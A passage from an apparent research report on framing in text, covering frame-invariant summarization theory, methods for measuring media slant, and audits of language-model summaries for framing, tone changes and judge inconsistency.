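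The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes the more radical argument that a rational person can knowingly value the same outcome differently under two descriptions. His example is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and considers them a proper response to a situation with several sides.

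Bermúdez's critics mostly accept that Agamemnon is torn but deny that he has these preferences. Weisel and Zultan (2022) think Bermúdez confuses preferences about outcomes with preferences about aspects of outcomes. On their view, Agamemnon faces an ordinary trade-off between obeying a goddess and sparing his child. Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, similarly reads the preferences as holding only when other things are equal. Fisher, in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022), objects that Agamemnon knows the two descriptions refer to one outcome, so Bermúdez has no good reason to confine Agamemnon's preferences to the outcome as described. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, criticizes Bermúdez for barely discussing whether the frames in the standard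 experiments are equivalent.

The trade-off reading seems the most natural because it explains Agamemnon's difficulty without giving up description invariance. But the two sides recommend much the same thing to a summarizer, which is to keep both descriptions. A report that mentions only "the sacrifice to Artemis" leaves out that he killed his daughter, one that mentions only "the murder of his daughter" leaves out his duty to the goddess, and one that uses the neutral "the death of Iphigenia" leaves out both.

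In *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie are sympathetic to Bermúdez but prefer a simpler argument for his conclusion. Description invariance assumes that a person's values always rank her options, and often they don't. Someone may value a mug at between $5 and $10, with no exact figure. If she buys it for $7 under one description and refuses it at that price under another, neither choice is a mistake. The Home Office still has reason to want frame-invariant summaries, because two asylum decisions can each be permissible and still treat like cases differently.

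### How much a summary has to lose

Information theory provides a measure of what a summary loses. The entropy *H*(*F*) is the uncertainty about *F* in bits, so a fact that is as likely to be true as false has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information *I*(*F*;*Z*) is the average number of bits by which learning *Z* reduces the uncertainty about *F*. The following derivation from standard identities is original to this report, not a published result about summaries.

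Let *F* be the facts in a text, *Z* its frame and *S* the summary. Someone who wants *S* to be free of *Z*'s influence could ask for either of two properties:

- **Independence:** *S* is statistically independent of *Z*, so that nobody who reads the summary can guess the source's frame any better than before.
- **Swap-invariance:** *S* stays the same when someone changes *Z* and leaves *F* alone. This is frame-invariance, with the facts and the frame written as separate variables.

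Independence is expensive. For any summary that has it:

1. *I*(*S*;*F*) ≤ *I*(*S*;*F*,*Z*), because a summary can't tell us less about two things together than about one of them.
2. *I*(*S*;*F*,*Z*) = *I*(*S*;*Z*) + *I*(*S*;*F*|*Z*) = *I*(*S*;*F*|*Z*), because independence makes *I*(*S*;*Z*) zero.
3. *I*(*S*;*F*|*Z*) ≤ *H*(*F*|*Z*) = *H*(*F*) − *I*(*F*;*Z*).

So the summary must lose at least *I*(*F*;*Z*) bits about the facts, which is exactly as much as the frame reveals about them.

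Suppose a summarizer receives articles about demonstrations. The only fact of interest is whether the demonstrators threw stones, which they did in half of the articles, so *H*(*F*) is one bit. Writers call the event a "riot" in 80% of the articles with stones and a "protest" in 80% of those without. After reading the word, the remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.722 bit. A summary that is independent of the word choice can convey no more than that about the stones, so it loses at least 0.278 bit.

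In this example the loss is larger. The sentence "The demonstrators threw stones" fails the requirement because 80% of the articles summarized this way used the word "riot". To meet the requirement, the summarizer has to withhold from some readers whether stones were thrown. The best it can do is state this fact whenever the writer's word doesn't fit it, and in only a quarter of the cases where the word does fit. Then, whichever word the writer used, 20% of summaries report stones, 20% report no stones and 60% omit the fact. Readers get 0.4 bit on average and lose 0.6.

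No other rule does better, because a message that makes the reader certain of stones has to be equally common among "protest" and "riot" articles. Only 20% of "protest" articles involve stones, so the message can cover at most 20% of either group. The same limit applies to messages that rule stones out. Messages that only make stones more or less likely can't make up the difference, because entropy is concave. The resulting summarizer is absurd because it is most informative about the articles whose writers chose the wrong word.

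A swap-invariant summary loses much less information. It can state *F* in full, using the same words whatever the writer called the event. It loses only what a reader could infer from the frame about matters the text doesn't state. Let *U* be such a matter, and suppose the summarizer works from *F* alone. A reader of the source learns *I*(*U*;*F*,*Z*) about *U*, while a reader of the summary learns at most *I*(*U*;*F*). The difference is *I*(*U*;*Z*|*F*).

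For the glass of water, *F* is the fact that the water is at the halfway mark, and *U* is whether the glass was full before. At the 70% and 30% rates, "half empty" or "half full" gives the reader 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bit of information about *U*. A summary that gives only the volume loses just that information. If the source had stated that the glass used to be full, that would be part of *F*, and a complete summary would lose nothing. The basketball experts were in a similar position, because they already knew what they could have inferred from the wording.

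A summary can be swap-invariant without losing much information only if someone can change the frame without changing the facts, which is usually possible for lexical framing. In informational framing, which is more common, the choice of facts is the frame, so a swap-invariant summary can keep only what the differently framed articles share, as with the headlines about Ukraine.

A useless summarizer can also pass both tests. If it summarizes every article as "An event took place", its output is independent of the frame and never changes when the frame does. The table compares four ways to summarize the demonstration articles.

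| What the summarizer does | Independent of the writer's word? | Same when only the word changes? | Share of *F* kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns "An event took place" | Yes | Yes | 0% |
| Withholds the fact by the rule above | Yes | No | 40% |
| States the fact in fixed words | No | Yes | 100% |
| Repeats only "riot" or "protest" | No | No | 28% |

In this example, every summarizer that passes both tests keeps 0%. If stones affect the summary and the writer's choice of word doesn't, "riot" articles will still get different summaries from "protest" articles on average, because more of them involve stones. So even if a classifier can guess the sources' frames from the summaries, the summarizer may not have copied those frames. An invariance score is also uninformative without a fidelity score, because the one-line summarizer would rank first on invariance alone.

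### Reporting the frame without adopting it

A summarizer can keep the information in a frame by attributing the frame to the writer, as in "Demonstrators threw stones at the police. The author calls it a riot." The reader learns both the fact and the writer's word for it, so she can infer as much from them as a reader of the article could.

The philosopher Levy (2022) argues in *Framing provides reasons* that framing works as implicit testimony, which a rational person should take into account. Attributing the frame makes this testimony explicit and identifies who gave it. For example, a patient who reads "the doctor gave the figure as a death rate" can ask the doctor why.

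An attributed summary changes when someone swaps "riot" for "protest" in the source, so a simple paired-input test would count it as a failure. A better test would check separately that the summarizer's own statements stay the same and that what it attributes to the author changes with the source. A summarizer that passed would be frame-invariant in its own statements and frame-preserving in its reports of other people's. This doesn't contradict the proof that no summarizer can be both when its sources are framed differently, because each property applies to a different part of the text.

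Attributing loaded words also has drawbacks. A summarizer that attributed every one could end up with a text as long as the source, so it has to choose which ones to attribute, and that choice is open to the usual objections about selection. An attributed word may also still influence the reader, as the reporter who expressed his sympathies through quotations from the draft resisters understood.

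It would be a mistake for a summarizer to save space by stating the inference directly, for example by changing "15% die" to "the treatment is riskier than usual". The doctor's wording makes this more probable, but she may have had another reason for quoting deaths, and the summary would attribute to her a claim she didn't make.

### Writers who frame in order to mislead

The argument so far depends on writers choosing their words honestly. When they don't, a frame may tell the reader nothing useful, or even mislead them. Fisher points out that a listener has reason to ignore these cues if she knows the speaker is insincere or unreliable.

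In *Friend or Foe*, Leong and McKenzie (2018) tested what happens when a speaker gains by deceiving the listener. In each of 73 pairs of students, a messenger chose a frame and a guesser tried to infer the reference point from it. For the first 16 rounds, both scored a point when the guess was right. For the next 16, the guesser scored for a right guess and the messenger for a wrong one. While the two had a common interest, messengers chose frames that fitted the reference point and guessers drew the matching inferences. Once their interests conflicted, messengers no longer chose frames consistently and guessers no longer drew different conclusions from different frames, so a summarizer could have removed the frames from these rounds without leaving the guessers worse off.

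It helped the guessers to know that the messenger wanted them to fail. Newspaper readers often have no such warning, and people can use frames to persuade when asked to. In an experiment Sher and McKenzie describe, participants told to persuade a listener to choose the certain program in the disease problem were more likely to use the "saved" wording than participants told to argue for the gamble.

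If a writer says "half empty" whatever the glass held before, a reader who trusts the 70% and 30% rates will raise her probability that the glass used to be full from 50% to 70%, although she has learned nothing. If the writer deliberately reverses the usual habit and says "half empty" mainly about glasses that used to be empty, the correct probability is 30%, and the reader is off by 40 percentage points. A summary that gave only the volume would have left her at 50%, which is off by 20 points.

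But a reader who knew of the reversal could correct for it and get the same 0.119 bit from this writer as from an honest one. Mutual information measures what a reader could learn if she knew the writer's habits, so it doesn't show whether removing a frame helps or harms a summary's actual readers. A summarizer that sees only one article usually can't tell whether the writer is honest either. If it removes the frame, it protects readers who would have trusted it, but hides from everyone that the writer was trying to steer them. If it attributes the frame to a named writer or newspaper, readers who know the source can discount the frame, but others may still believe it.

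## How slant and framing are measured in text

To discount a newspaper's framing, a reader has to know which way the newspaper leans. Researchers measure this in several ways, and their results can conflict. *A Measure of Media Bias* (Groseclose and Milyo, 2005) scored 20 American news outlets and rated the news pages of the Wall Street Journal the most liberal. *Fair and Balanced?* (Budak, Goel and Rao, 2016) ranked the Journal the third most conservative of 15 outlets. The AllSides roundup on aid to Ukraine used the Journal as the center source.

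These results come from different years and different kinds of article, so the Journal may have varied. But the methods also measure different things. Slant is a text's measured leaning toward one political side. It is always relative to a zero point, the score that counts as leaning neither way. A measure is reliable if different coders, or the same coder on another day, give a text the same score. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to, so a framing score shouldn't depend on a text's subject or how cheerful it is.

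### Citations of think tanks

Groseclose and Milyo looked at which think tanks and pressure groups journalists quote. Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal lobbying group, scores members of Congress on their votes from 0 to 100, with 100 the most liberal. The researchers counted how often members cited each of 200 groups between 1993 and 2002, and how often news stories cited the same groups. For each news outlet, they estimated the ADA score of a member with the same pattern of citations. They left out editorials, citations that criticized a group, and citations that labeled it, for example as "conservative".

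In their model, a member with score *x* cites group *j* with probability

exp(*a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*x*) / Σₖ exp(*a*ₖ + *b*ₖ*x*)

Here *b*ⱼ is larger for groups that liberals prefer to cite, and *a*ⱼ covers other reasons for citing a group, such as a reputation for good research. The same formula describes an outlet's citations, with its unknown score *c* in place of *x*. The researchers chose the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that made the observed citations most likely.

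The calculation is simple with only two groups. Groseclose and Milyo set *b* to 0 for the conservative Heritage Foundation and estimated it at 0.038 for the Brookings Institution. If members with a score of 50 cite the two equally often, a newspaper that cites Brookings twice as often as Heritage scores 50 + (ln 2)/0.038, or about 68.

With all the groups included, the New York Times scored 73.7, about the same as the Democratic senator Joe Lieberman. *Special Report* on Fox News scored 39.7 and the Washington Times 35.4. The researchers put the average American voter at 50.1, which made 18 of the 20 outlets left of center.

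This result depends on reporters and politicians citing groups for the same reasons. Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, gives several reasons to doubt that they do. A reporter may call the liberal Center on Budget and Policy Priorities because its analysts understand the tax system, or quote the civil rights group NAACP in a story about racism without looking for an opponent. Congress may cite Heritage more often than the press does simply because Heritage works hard to influence legislators. In each case the method would make the press look more liberal than it is.

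Groseclose and Milyo tested the point about expertise by adding indicators of scholarly quality, such as whether a group has "fellows" on its staff. The average outlet's score moved by less than three points. Nyhan doubts that the indicators capture expertise, since they put the conservative Family Research Council in the same category as the RAND Corporation. The citations can also reflect a single dispute. Members who cited the American Civil Liberties Union had an average score of 49.8, which would make it a centrist group. Conservatives had often cited its opposition to a campaign finance bill. Without the citations by Republican senator Mitch McConnell, the average rises to 55.9.

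### Partisan phrases

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, compared the vocabulary of 433 newspapers with that of Congress in 2005. They began by finding phrases that one party used much more than the other. For a phrase of a given length, let *f*ᴿ and *f*ᴰ be the number of times Republicans and Democrats used it, and let *g*ᴿ and *g*ᴰ be their uses of all other phrases of that length. The researchers ranked phrases by

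χ² = (*f*ᴿ*g*ᴰ − *f*ᴰ*g*ᴿ)² / [(*f*ᴿ + *f*ᴰ)(*f*ᴿ + *g*ᴿ)(*f*ᴰ + *g*ᴰ)(*g*ᴿ + *g*ᴰ)]

This is zero when a phrase makes up the same share of both parties' speech. (The usual chi-squared statistic also multiplies by the total number of phrases, which doesn't change the ranking.)

In Congress that year, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said them 35 and 195 times. If these were the only two phrases anyone used, the value for "death tax" would be

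(365 × 195 − 35 × 46)² / (400 × 411 × 230 × 241) ≈ 0.53

on a scale from 0 to 1. A plain ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would have favored phrases that one Republican happened to say once and no Democrat said at all. After removing phrases that were too rare or too common in newspapers, Gentzkow and Shapiro kept the 500 two-word and 500 three-word phrases with the highest values.

They then turned phrase counts into a score. As a measure of each member's ideology, *y*, they used George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the member's district or state. For each phrase *p*, they fitted a line, *a*ₚ + *b*ₚ*y*, that predicts the phrase's share of a member's speech from *y*. If *s*ₚ is the phrase's share in a newspaper, the newspaper's slant is

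*ŷ* = Σ *b*ₚ(*s*ₚ − *a*ₚ) / Σ *b*ₚ²

For a small example, suppose members use "death tax" for 20% of their mentions of the tax where Bush won 40% of the vote, and for 80% where he won 60%. The line for "death tax" then has *a* = −1 and *b* = 3, and the line for "estate tax" has *a* = 2 and *b* = −3. The Washington Post actually used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", which gives shares of 0.932 and 0.068. Its score is

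*ŷ* = [3(0.068 + 1) − 3(0.932 − 2)] / (9 + 9) ≈ 0.36

So the Post's wording resembles that of a member of Congress from a place where Bush got 36% of the vote. The Washington Times, which used "estate tax" only 1.3 times as often as "death tax", would score 0.48.

Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated that about 63% of the variation among newspapers' slant scores is probably noise. They based this on a test with members of Congress, in which the method's estimates had a correlation of 0.61 with the members' actual ideology. The newspapers' scores had a correlation of 0.40 with readers' ratings of the papers, although those ratings also covered opinion pages.

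Some of the phrases are clearly lexical framing. A Republican consultant had advised candidates to say "personal accounts" and never "private accounts" when discussing changes to Social Security, and both phrases are on the list. But the list also includes "natural gas", "Rosa Parks" and "Grand Ole Opry", subjects that one party happened to mention more. The researchers excluded the Chicago Defender, a historically Black newspaper, because it scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Much of that gap came from the phrase "African American", which strongly predicts a liberal speaker in Congress but in the Defender mostly reflects whom the newspaper writes about.

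Groseclose had cited the agreement between the two methods as support for his own. Nyhan checked the six outlets scored by both methods and found a correlation of 0.36. The correlation rises to 0.94 without the Wall Street Journal and falls to −0.90 without the Washington Times. A comparison that depends so heavily on one newspaper can't validate either method, though Nyhan considers partisan phrases the better starting point.

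### What word counts miss

A short news report might read, "Congress voted to repeal the estate tax. Supporters say it forces families to sell their farms. Opponents say that few families pay it." Suppose "estate tax" is the only phrase in it from Gentzkow and Shapiro's list. If a summarizer deleted either the supporters' sentence or the opponents', the slant score would stay the same, because the formula uses only the shares of the listed phrases. Yet the two shortened reports would favor opposite sides. Changing "estate" to "death" would change the score a great deal.

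Citation counts do slightly better, since leaving out one side's expert changes them. But they don't detect omitted facts, which Groseclose and Milyo consider far more common than false statements. One of their examples is a 2002 Washington Times story about Congress setting aside $304,000 to restore opera houses. The story didn't mention that this was a tiny part of the federal budget, and leaving that out doesn't change the number of think tanks cited.

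Under another definition, by the economists Mullainathan and Shleifer, a journalist is unbiased only if she reports every relevant fact. Groseclose and Milyo think this would be nearly impossible to apply, because nobody could list all the facts relevant to a news story. It is much more practical for summaries, because a source contains a limited number of statements. A tester can list them and check which ones the summary left out, but still has to decide which omissions matter.

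### Ratings by readers and editors

Budak and colleagues recruited 749 online workers to read and rate 10,502 political articles from 2013. The workers rated how positive or negative each article was toward Democrats and, separately, toward Republicans, on five-point scales. If *d* and *r* are these ratings, each from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), the article's score is (*r* − *d*)/2. A negative score means the article leans left, and a positive score means it leans right.

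On average, the New York Times scored −0.05 and Fox News 0.11, a difference of 0.16. Moving one of an article's two ratings by a single step has a larger effect, 0.25. Opinion articles accounted for much of the difference between the outlets, since Fox scored 0.28 on opinion and only 0.03 on news.

Two workers rated each article, one of whom could see the outlet's name, and they agreed 81% of the time. Raw agreement looks better than it is when most articles belong to one category. In the New York Times, for example, about 70% of news articles were neutral, 20% leaned left and 10% leaned right. Two people who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of articles. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

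κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With these proportions, 81% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.59, which is respectable but leaves 19% of the articles in dispute.

The larger problem is validity, because the workers rated how an article treats the political parties, which is closer to sentiment than to framing. An article can present a rail strike as the drivers' fault without making either political party look good or bad. An accurate report can also get a partisan score. Stories about Republican scandals got the most left-leaning scores of any topic in both the New York Times and Fox News, presumably because scandals make the party look bad.

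Comparing outlets in the same data can reveal some omissions. Scandals involving Democrats made up 4% of political articles in the New York Times and almost 10% on Fox. For scandals involving Republicans, the figures were 4% and 1.5%. The two outlets otherwise covered topics in similar proportions.

AllSides rates over 2,400 sources on its *Media Bias* page, and AI researchers often treat its labels as the correct answers. Its editorial reviewers place each outlet on a scale from −6 (left) to 6 (right), which AllSides calls a "subjective determination". Scores from −0.99 to 0.99 count as "Center". In its blind surveys, people rate articles without knowing the outlet. AllSides averages the ratings within each of five groups, from self-described left to self-described right, and then averages across the groups. In February 2026, AllSides introduced a review in which its editors rate material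 independently instead of mainly discussing it as a panel. This makes it possible to check how much they agree before they influence one another.

An outlet's label is a weak guide to any one article, as the mix of articles in the New York Times shows. Averaging ratings across groups can also hide disagreement. If people on the left rate an outlet 3 and people on the right rate it −3, its average is zero, the same as for an outlet that everyone considers neutral.

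### Coding the frames themselves

Other researchers have coders mark frames directly. Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015) built *The Media Frames Corpus* from American newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. Their coders assigned passages to 15 broad categories, including economics, morality, fairness, legality, crime and punishment, health and safety, and cultural identity. Coders can reasonably disagree about such labels, since a sentence about foreign nurses filling hospital vacancies could count as economics or as health.

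These categories come closer to emphasis framing than party sentiment does, but they don't show which side a text favors. An article claiming that immigration raises wages has the same economic frame as one claiming that it lowers them. A summary could therefore reverse its source's argument and still fall in the same category.

Fan and colleagues' dataset, BASIL, avoids this problem because its annotators marked passages that could sway a reader's feelings about someone in the story. They read all three reports of an event, so they could also see what each outlet had left out. This kind of coding is probably the most valid method here for studying framing, but it is slow and, given how little the annotators agreed at first, not very reliable.

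### Language models as coders

Language models can read far more text than human coders. *The Media Bias Detector* (2025) describes a system that uses them to label hundreds of news articles a day by topic, tone and political lean. The paper also warns that "bothsidesism" can pass for neutrality. A model that checks only for one-sided language could give an article with this fault a perfect score.

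How well models agree with people depends on the task. Pastorino and Moosavi report that a jury of three GPT models reached a kappa of 0.616 against expert labels when judging whether news summaries were framed. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models label whole articles left, center or right, and the best reached only 0.221 against the AllSides labels. That low agreement may be due as much to the labels as to the models, since an article's political side is often unclear from its text.

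*JANUS* (2026), a test of how models distort facts when they have a goal to promote, used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to score the framing of each statement as −1, 0 or 1, with 0 for a neutral expression of the fact. The scores matched manual labels in 79 of 100 cases (a kappa of about 0.69). In 18 of the 21 disagreements, one of the two labels was 0, so the disagreements were mostly about whether a statement was framed at all rather than in which direction.

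The question given to a model coder is also framed. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 models to judge the same material twice, with a positive and a negative version of one question. For example, they asked whether a response gave concrete guidance for a prohibited goal, such as writing a phishing email, and then whether it avoided doing so. A consistent judge must answer yes to one question and no to the other. In one case, a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible reason each time.

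All 14 models gave contradictory answers on some items. The average contradiction rate across four tasks ranged from 5.69% for GPT-5-mini to 66.29% for the smallest Llama model, with about a billion parameters. Larger models were generally more consistent, but a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave contradictory answers on 70.9% of toxicity judgments, compared with 5.7% for a Qwen model half its size. Llama models tended to answer yes to both questions, and OpenAI's models tended to answer no.

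The tasks were judging truthfulness, toxicity, grammar and compliance with harmful requests, so the rates for coding frames may differ. Still, we can calculate how such contradictions would affect a measured rate of framing. Suppose a judge answers "Is this summary framed?" and "Is this summary free of framing?" for many summaries. Let *w* be the share it consistently calls framed, *u* the share where it answers yes to both questions, and *v* the share where it answers no to both. The first question gives a framing rate of *w* + *u*, and the second gives *w* + *v*. The two rates differ by |*u* − *v*|, which is at most the contradiction rate, *u* + *v*.

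The wording could change the result by up to 5.7 percentage points at GPT-5-mini's rate of contradictory answers, and by almost 24 points at the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rate of 23.69%. If yes-yes and no-no answers are equally common, both wordings will give the same overall rate even though many individual labels are unreliable. A researcher can find these cases by asking both questions, then have a person review the contradictions.

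Models can also change their verdicts when the new wording contains no negation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two instructions with the same meaning, one telling the model to be an "impartial judge" and the other to be a "fair and unbiased evaluator" working step by step. The majority verdict over repeated runs changed on several of the ten questions. Ten questions are too few to estimate a general rate, but the result shows why researchers should publish the exact prompt along with the model's name. *FramingQA* (September 2026) reported that models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact when researchers reworded the question to name either the correct answer or a wrong one.

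### Where the zero comes from

Every measure used to rate a text as neutral depends on a zero point that someone chose. The table shows how a text could score zero on four of these measures and still be framed.

| Instrument | What scores zero | How a framed text could get the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Groseclose and Milyo | Citing groups as a member of Congress with a score of 50.1 would | It quotes the right mix of experts and leaves out a key fact |
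| Budak and colleagues | Treating both parties equally well or badly | It condemns both parties and ignores a third view |
| AllSides | An outlet that reviewers place at the middle of the scale | It makes an assumption that reviewers on both sides share |
| *JANUS* | A statement that the judge considers a neutral expression of a fact | The fact is one that helps only one side |

Gentzkow and Shapiro say that their index compares newspapers with one another and not with "unbiased" reporting, so they don't have to set a zero point for slant.

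Groseclose and Milyo explain in detail how they chose 50.1, so readers can easily see how much depends on that choice. It is the midpoint between the average House and Senate scores from 1995 to 1999, after they added imaginary members for Washington, D.C., and weighted senators by state population. They preferred averages to medians because few members scored near the middle, which makes the median unstable. The House median was 40.61 and the Senate median was 58.19.

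With the House median as zero, *Special Report* on Fox News would be less than one point from the center, closer than any of the other 19 outlets. With the same coverage but the Senate median as zero, it would be more than 18 points to the right, and PBS's *NewsHour*, ABC's *Good Morning America* and CNN's *NewsNight* would also be right of center. Groseclose and Milyo acknowledge that nearly all the outlets might count as right-leaning by a worldwide standard. Nyhan objects that the truth does not always lie at the center, and that the center of Congress moves at elections, so a newspaper would have to change whom it quotes after each one to stay "unbiased".

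The zero point is no more natural when crowds or editors set it. AllSides says its ratings reflect the average view of Americans, so the center would be somewhere else in another country or decade. Its marketing director told Poynter (2021), a journalism institute, that "Unbiased news doesn't exist," and AllSides warns that "Center" doesn't mean better.

Someone testing a summarizer can avoid choosing a political center by measuring the summary's slant relative to the source's. If *m* is the measured slant of a text, then *m*(summary) − *m*(source) estimates how much the summarizer changed the slant. The subtraction cancels any constant error, such as an instrument placing every text two points too far left.

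But subtraction only removes errors that affect both texts equally. *JANUS* measured the framing effect by comparing paired texts, and the result still depended on the judge. With a larger Llama model as the judge instead of Qwen3-8B, the effect rose from 0.185 to 0.294 for one model's texts and from 0.234 to 0.315 for another's. Both judges found framing in both sets, but if the acceptable limit had been 0.25, both models would have passed with the Qwen judge and failed with the Llama judge.

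## Audits of what language models write when asked to summarize

Researchers have reported that language models frame the news more often than journalists do, that they understate political differences, and that their "neutral" summaries lean left. Some audits compared the models' summaries with journalists' summaries, others with the source texts, and others with partisan summaries by the same model. Most of the audits also used a language model as the judge, so some of their findings may be due to the judge's errors.

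### More frames than the BBC's own summaries

Pastorino and Moosavi examined 15,499 summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC news articles. The articles come from XSum, a dataset that pairs each one with a single-sentence summary by a BBC journalist. Reducing an article to one sentence forces a summarizer to choose what to stress, so the dataset suits a study of framing. A jury of three GPT models voted on whether each machine summary was framed. To check the jury's votes, a linguist labeled 320 of the summaries and settled doubtful cases with a second expert.

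When the jury called a summary framed, the experts agreed 77.8% of the time. They also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the jury had passed. Pastorino and Moosavi use these two figures as weights. If the jury flags a share *q* of a system's summaries, the system's estimated framing rate is

0.778*q* + 0.163(1 − *q*)

For a system whose summaries the jury flags 40% of the time, this gives 0.311 + 0.098 = 0.409. Scores can range only from 16.3%, when the jury flags none of a system's summaries, to 77.8%, when it flags all of them. A ten-point gap between two systems in the jury's votes shrinks to about six points in their scores.

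The weights are valid only if a "framed" verdict is equally trustworthy for every system, which is unlikely. If a system rarely frames, a larger share of the jury's "framed" verdicts about it will be false alarms. Suppose the jury flagged 144 of the 320 labeled summaries, which fits the reported kappa of 0.616. Then the experts found about 141 framed summaries, of which the jury caught 112 (79%), and the jury wrongly flagged 32 of the other 179 (18%). At those error rates, the jury would flag 18% of the summaries from a system that never framed, and the formula would put that system's framing rate at 27%. For a system that always framed, the formula would give 65%. The real differences between systems may therefore be larger than the published ones.

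The journalists' summaries had the highest framing rate on politics, about 53%, and the lowest on health and science, 31%. Nearly all the more capable models, such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA, exceeded the journalists' rate in politics, and many of them did in health and science too. The 31% is hard to interpret because it corresponds to the jury flagging about 24% of the journalists' health and science summaries, not far above the 18% it might have flagged by mistake if none were framed.

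The effect of model size is mixed. Large models had higher framing rates than small ones such as BART and FLAN-T5, whose rates were often lower than the journalists'. Pastorino and Moosavi suspect that the small models' summaries were often too poor to convey any frame. But within a model family, larger versions tended to frame slightly less (a correlation of −0.44), so the way developers trained a model probably matters more than its size. Extra training on XSum lowered a system's framing rate by 7.8 to 19.3 points (95% confidence interval). XSum contains thousands of BBC summaries, so these systems may simply have learned to write like the BBC.

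Length may explain a little of the variation, since a longer text has more room for a loaded phrase. Framed texts averaged 147 words and the others 83, but the correlation between length and framing was only 0.19.

All 27 systems are old, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and models of its generation, and all the articles are in English. More fundamentally, nobody labeled the articles for framing, so the audit can't detect whether frames pass from an article into its summary, as the benchmark's name, Frame In, Frame Out, suggests they do. If an article calls a policy reckless and the summary repeats the word, the summary counts as framed, although the summarizer added nothing. The audit measures how far summaries are from frame-free but provides little evidence about whether a summarizer is frame-preserving.

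### Changes of tone between source and summary

An auditor has to score both the source and the summary to find out what the summarizer changed. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) did this for tone in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. They had six models from five families summarize 1,000 news interviews from CNN and NPR and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then labeled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases.

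The first version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, covered four models and gave a figure of 21.86%. The figure rose only because Alessa and colleagues added two newer models at a peer reviewer's request. Gemma-3-27B changed the tone of 41.9% of the interviews and 26.5% of the reviews, and Qwen3-4B changed 45.9% and 27.8%. These rates average 35.5%, so the newer models did worse on this measure.

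The table averages the changes made by the four original models.

| Change from source to summary | Interviews | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to neutral | 10.8% | 4.3% |
| Positive to neutral | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| Neutral to negative | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| Neutral to positive | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Negative to positive | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Positive to negative | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Any change | 23.8% | 20.0% |

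Nearly two-thirds of the changes ended at neutral. For reviews the typical change was the loss of a customer's enthusiasm, and one small model, Phi-3-mini, did this to 21.2% of them. Interviews show a second pattern, because about 8% went from neutral to negative. A summary that drops the pleasantries and keeps the bad news would have this effect. Complete reversals were rare. (Alessa and colleagues later tested whether changes toward the positive affect purchases.)

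In Quan's *Soft Deception by Design*, by contrast, AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves, by 0.23 on average and by up to 0.45 for low-quality hotels. Flattening can explain the increase for bad hotels, but it should also have made the summaries for good hotels less positive by about as much, so the average increase suggests that the summaries added some positivity as well. Unlike the Amazon summaries, which each condensed one customer's opinion, the hotel summaries combined many guests' opinions, so they could also become more positive by giving less space to guests who complained.

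The judge's mistakes could account for much of the Amazon result. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini matched the customer's star rating, grouped into three classes, 92% of the time. Suppose it labels both sources and summaries with this accuracy, its errors are independent, and no summary changes the tone. It would then get both labels right in 0.92² = 84.6% of cases, and almost all the rest, about 15%, would look like changes. The measured rates for GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models on reviews were 14.5% to 16.0%. The errors are probably not independent, since an ambiguous review tends to produce an ambiguous summary, so they should produce fewer false changes than this. But the check used a different question, asking for a score out of five, and it didn't cover interviews. The 42% and 46% for interviews are too high for errors at this rate to explain, unless the judge is much less accurate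 on news.

Tone is also only a rough proxy for framing. The published peer reviews of the paper by Alessa and colleagues include the objections that some changes of tone are reasonable editorial judgment and that, without human-written summaries, nobody can tell whether the models do worse than people. The researchers replied that companies use language models at a scale where people could not write the summaries, so the models should be judged by whether their error rate is acceptable. They also argued that every part of an interview is equally valid. The reviewer in charge accepted that a summary should almost never change the sentiment of the review it summarizes, but answered the claim about interviews with "If this were true, there would be no point in summarization."

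That claim matters for the paper's second measure, position bias. Alessa and colleagues cut each source into three equal parts and used a language model's numerical representations to calculate how similar the summary was to each part. They counted a summary as biased if its similarity to the first part exceeded its similarity to the middle by more than 0.05. This happened in 10.12% of cases, up from 5.94% in the first version. Again the newer models raised the average, with rates between 13.0% and 23.7%. A lean toward the beginning is a form of informational framing if the beginning favors one side. It can also be sound practice, since a speaker may state the main point first. The researchers acknowledge that the 0.05 threshold is arbitrary, and the measure ignores the last third of the source.

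### Attempts to correct the summaries

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies, 15 of them for summaries and three for false statements about the news. The simplest was an instruction. It told the model that it was an unbiased summarizer, and that it should avoid framing bias, keep the original sentiment and not leave out the middle. The first version of the paper gives these rates of changed tone:

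| Model | Interviews, before and after | Reviews, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1%, 20.9% | 14.9%, 24.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.9%, 21.0% | 14.5%, 15.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 26.2%, 24.9% | 34.5%, 25.5% |

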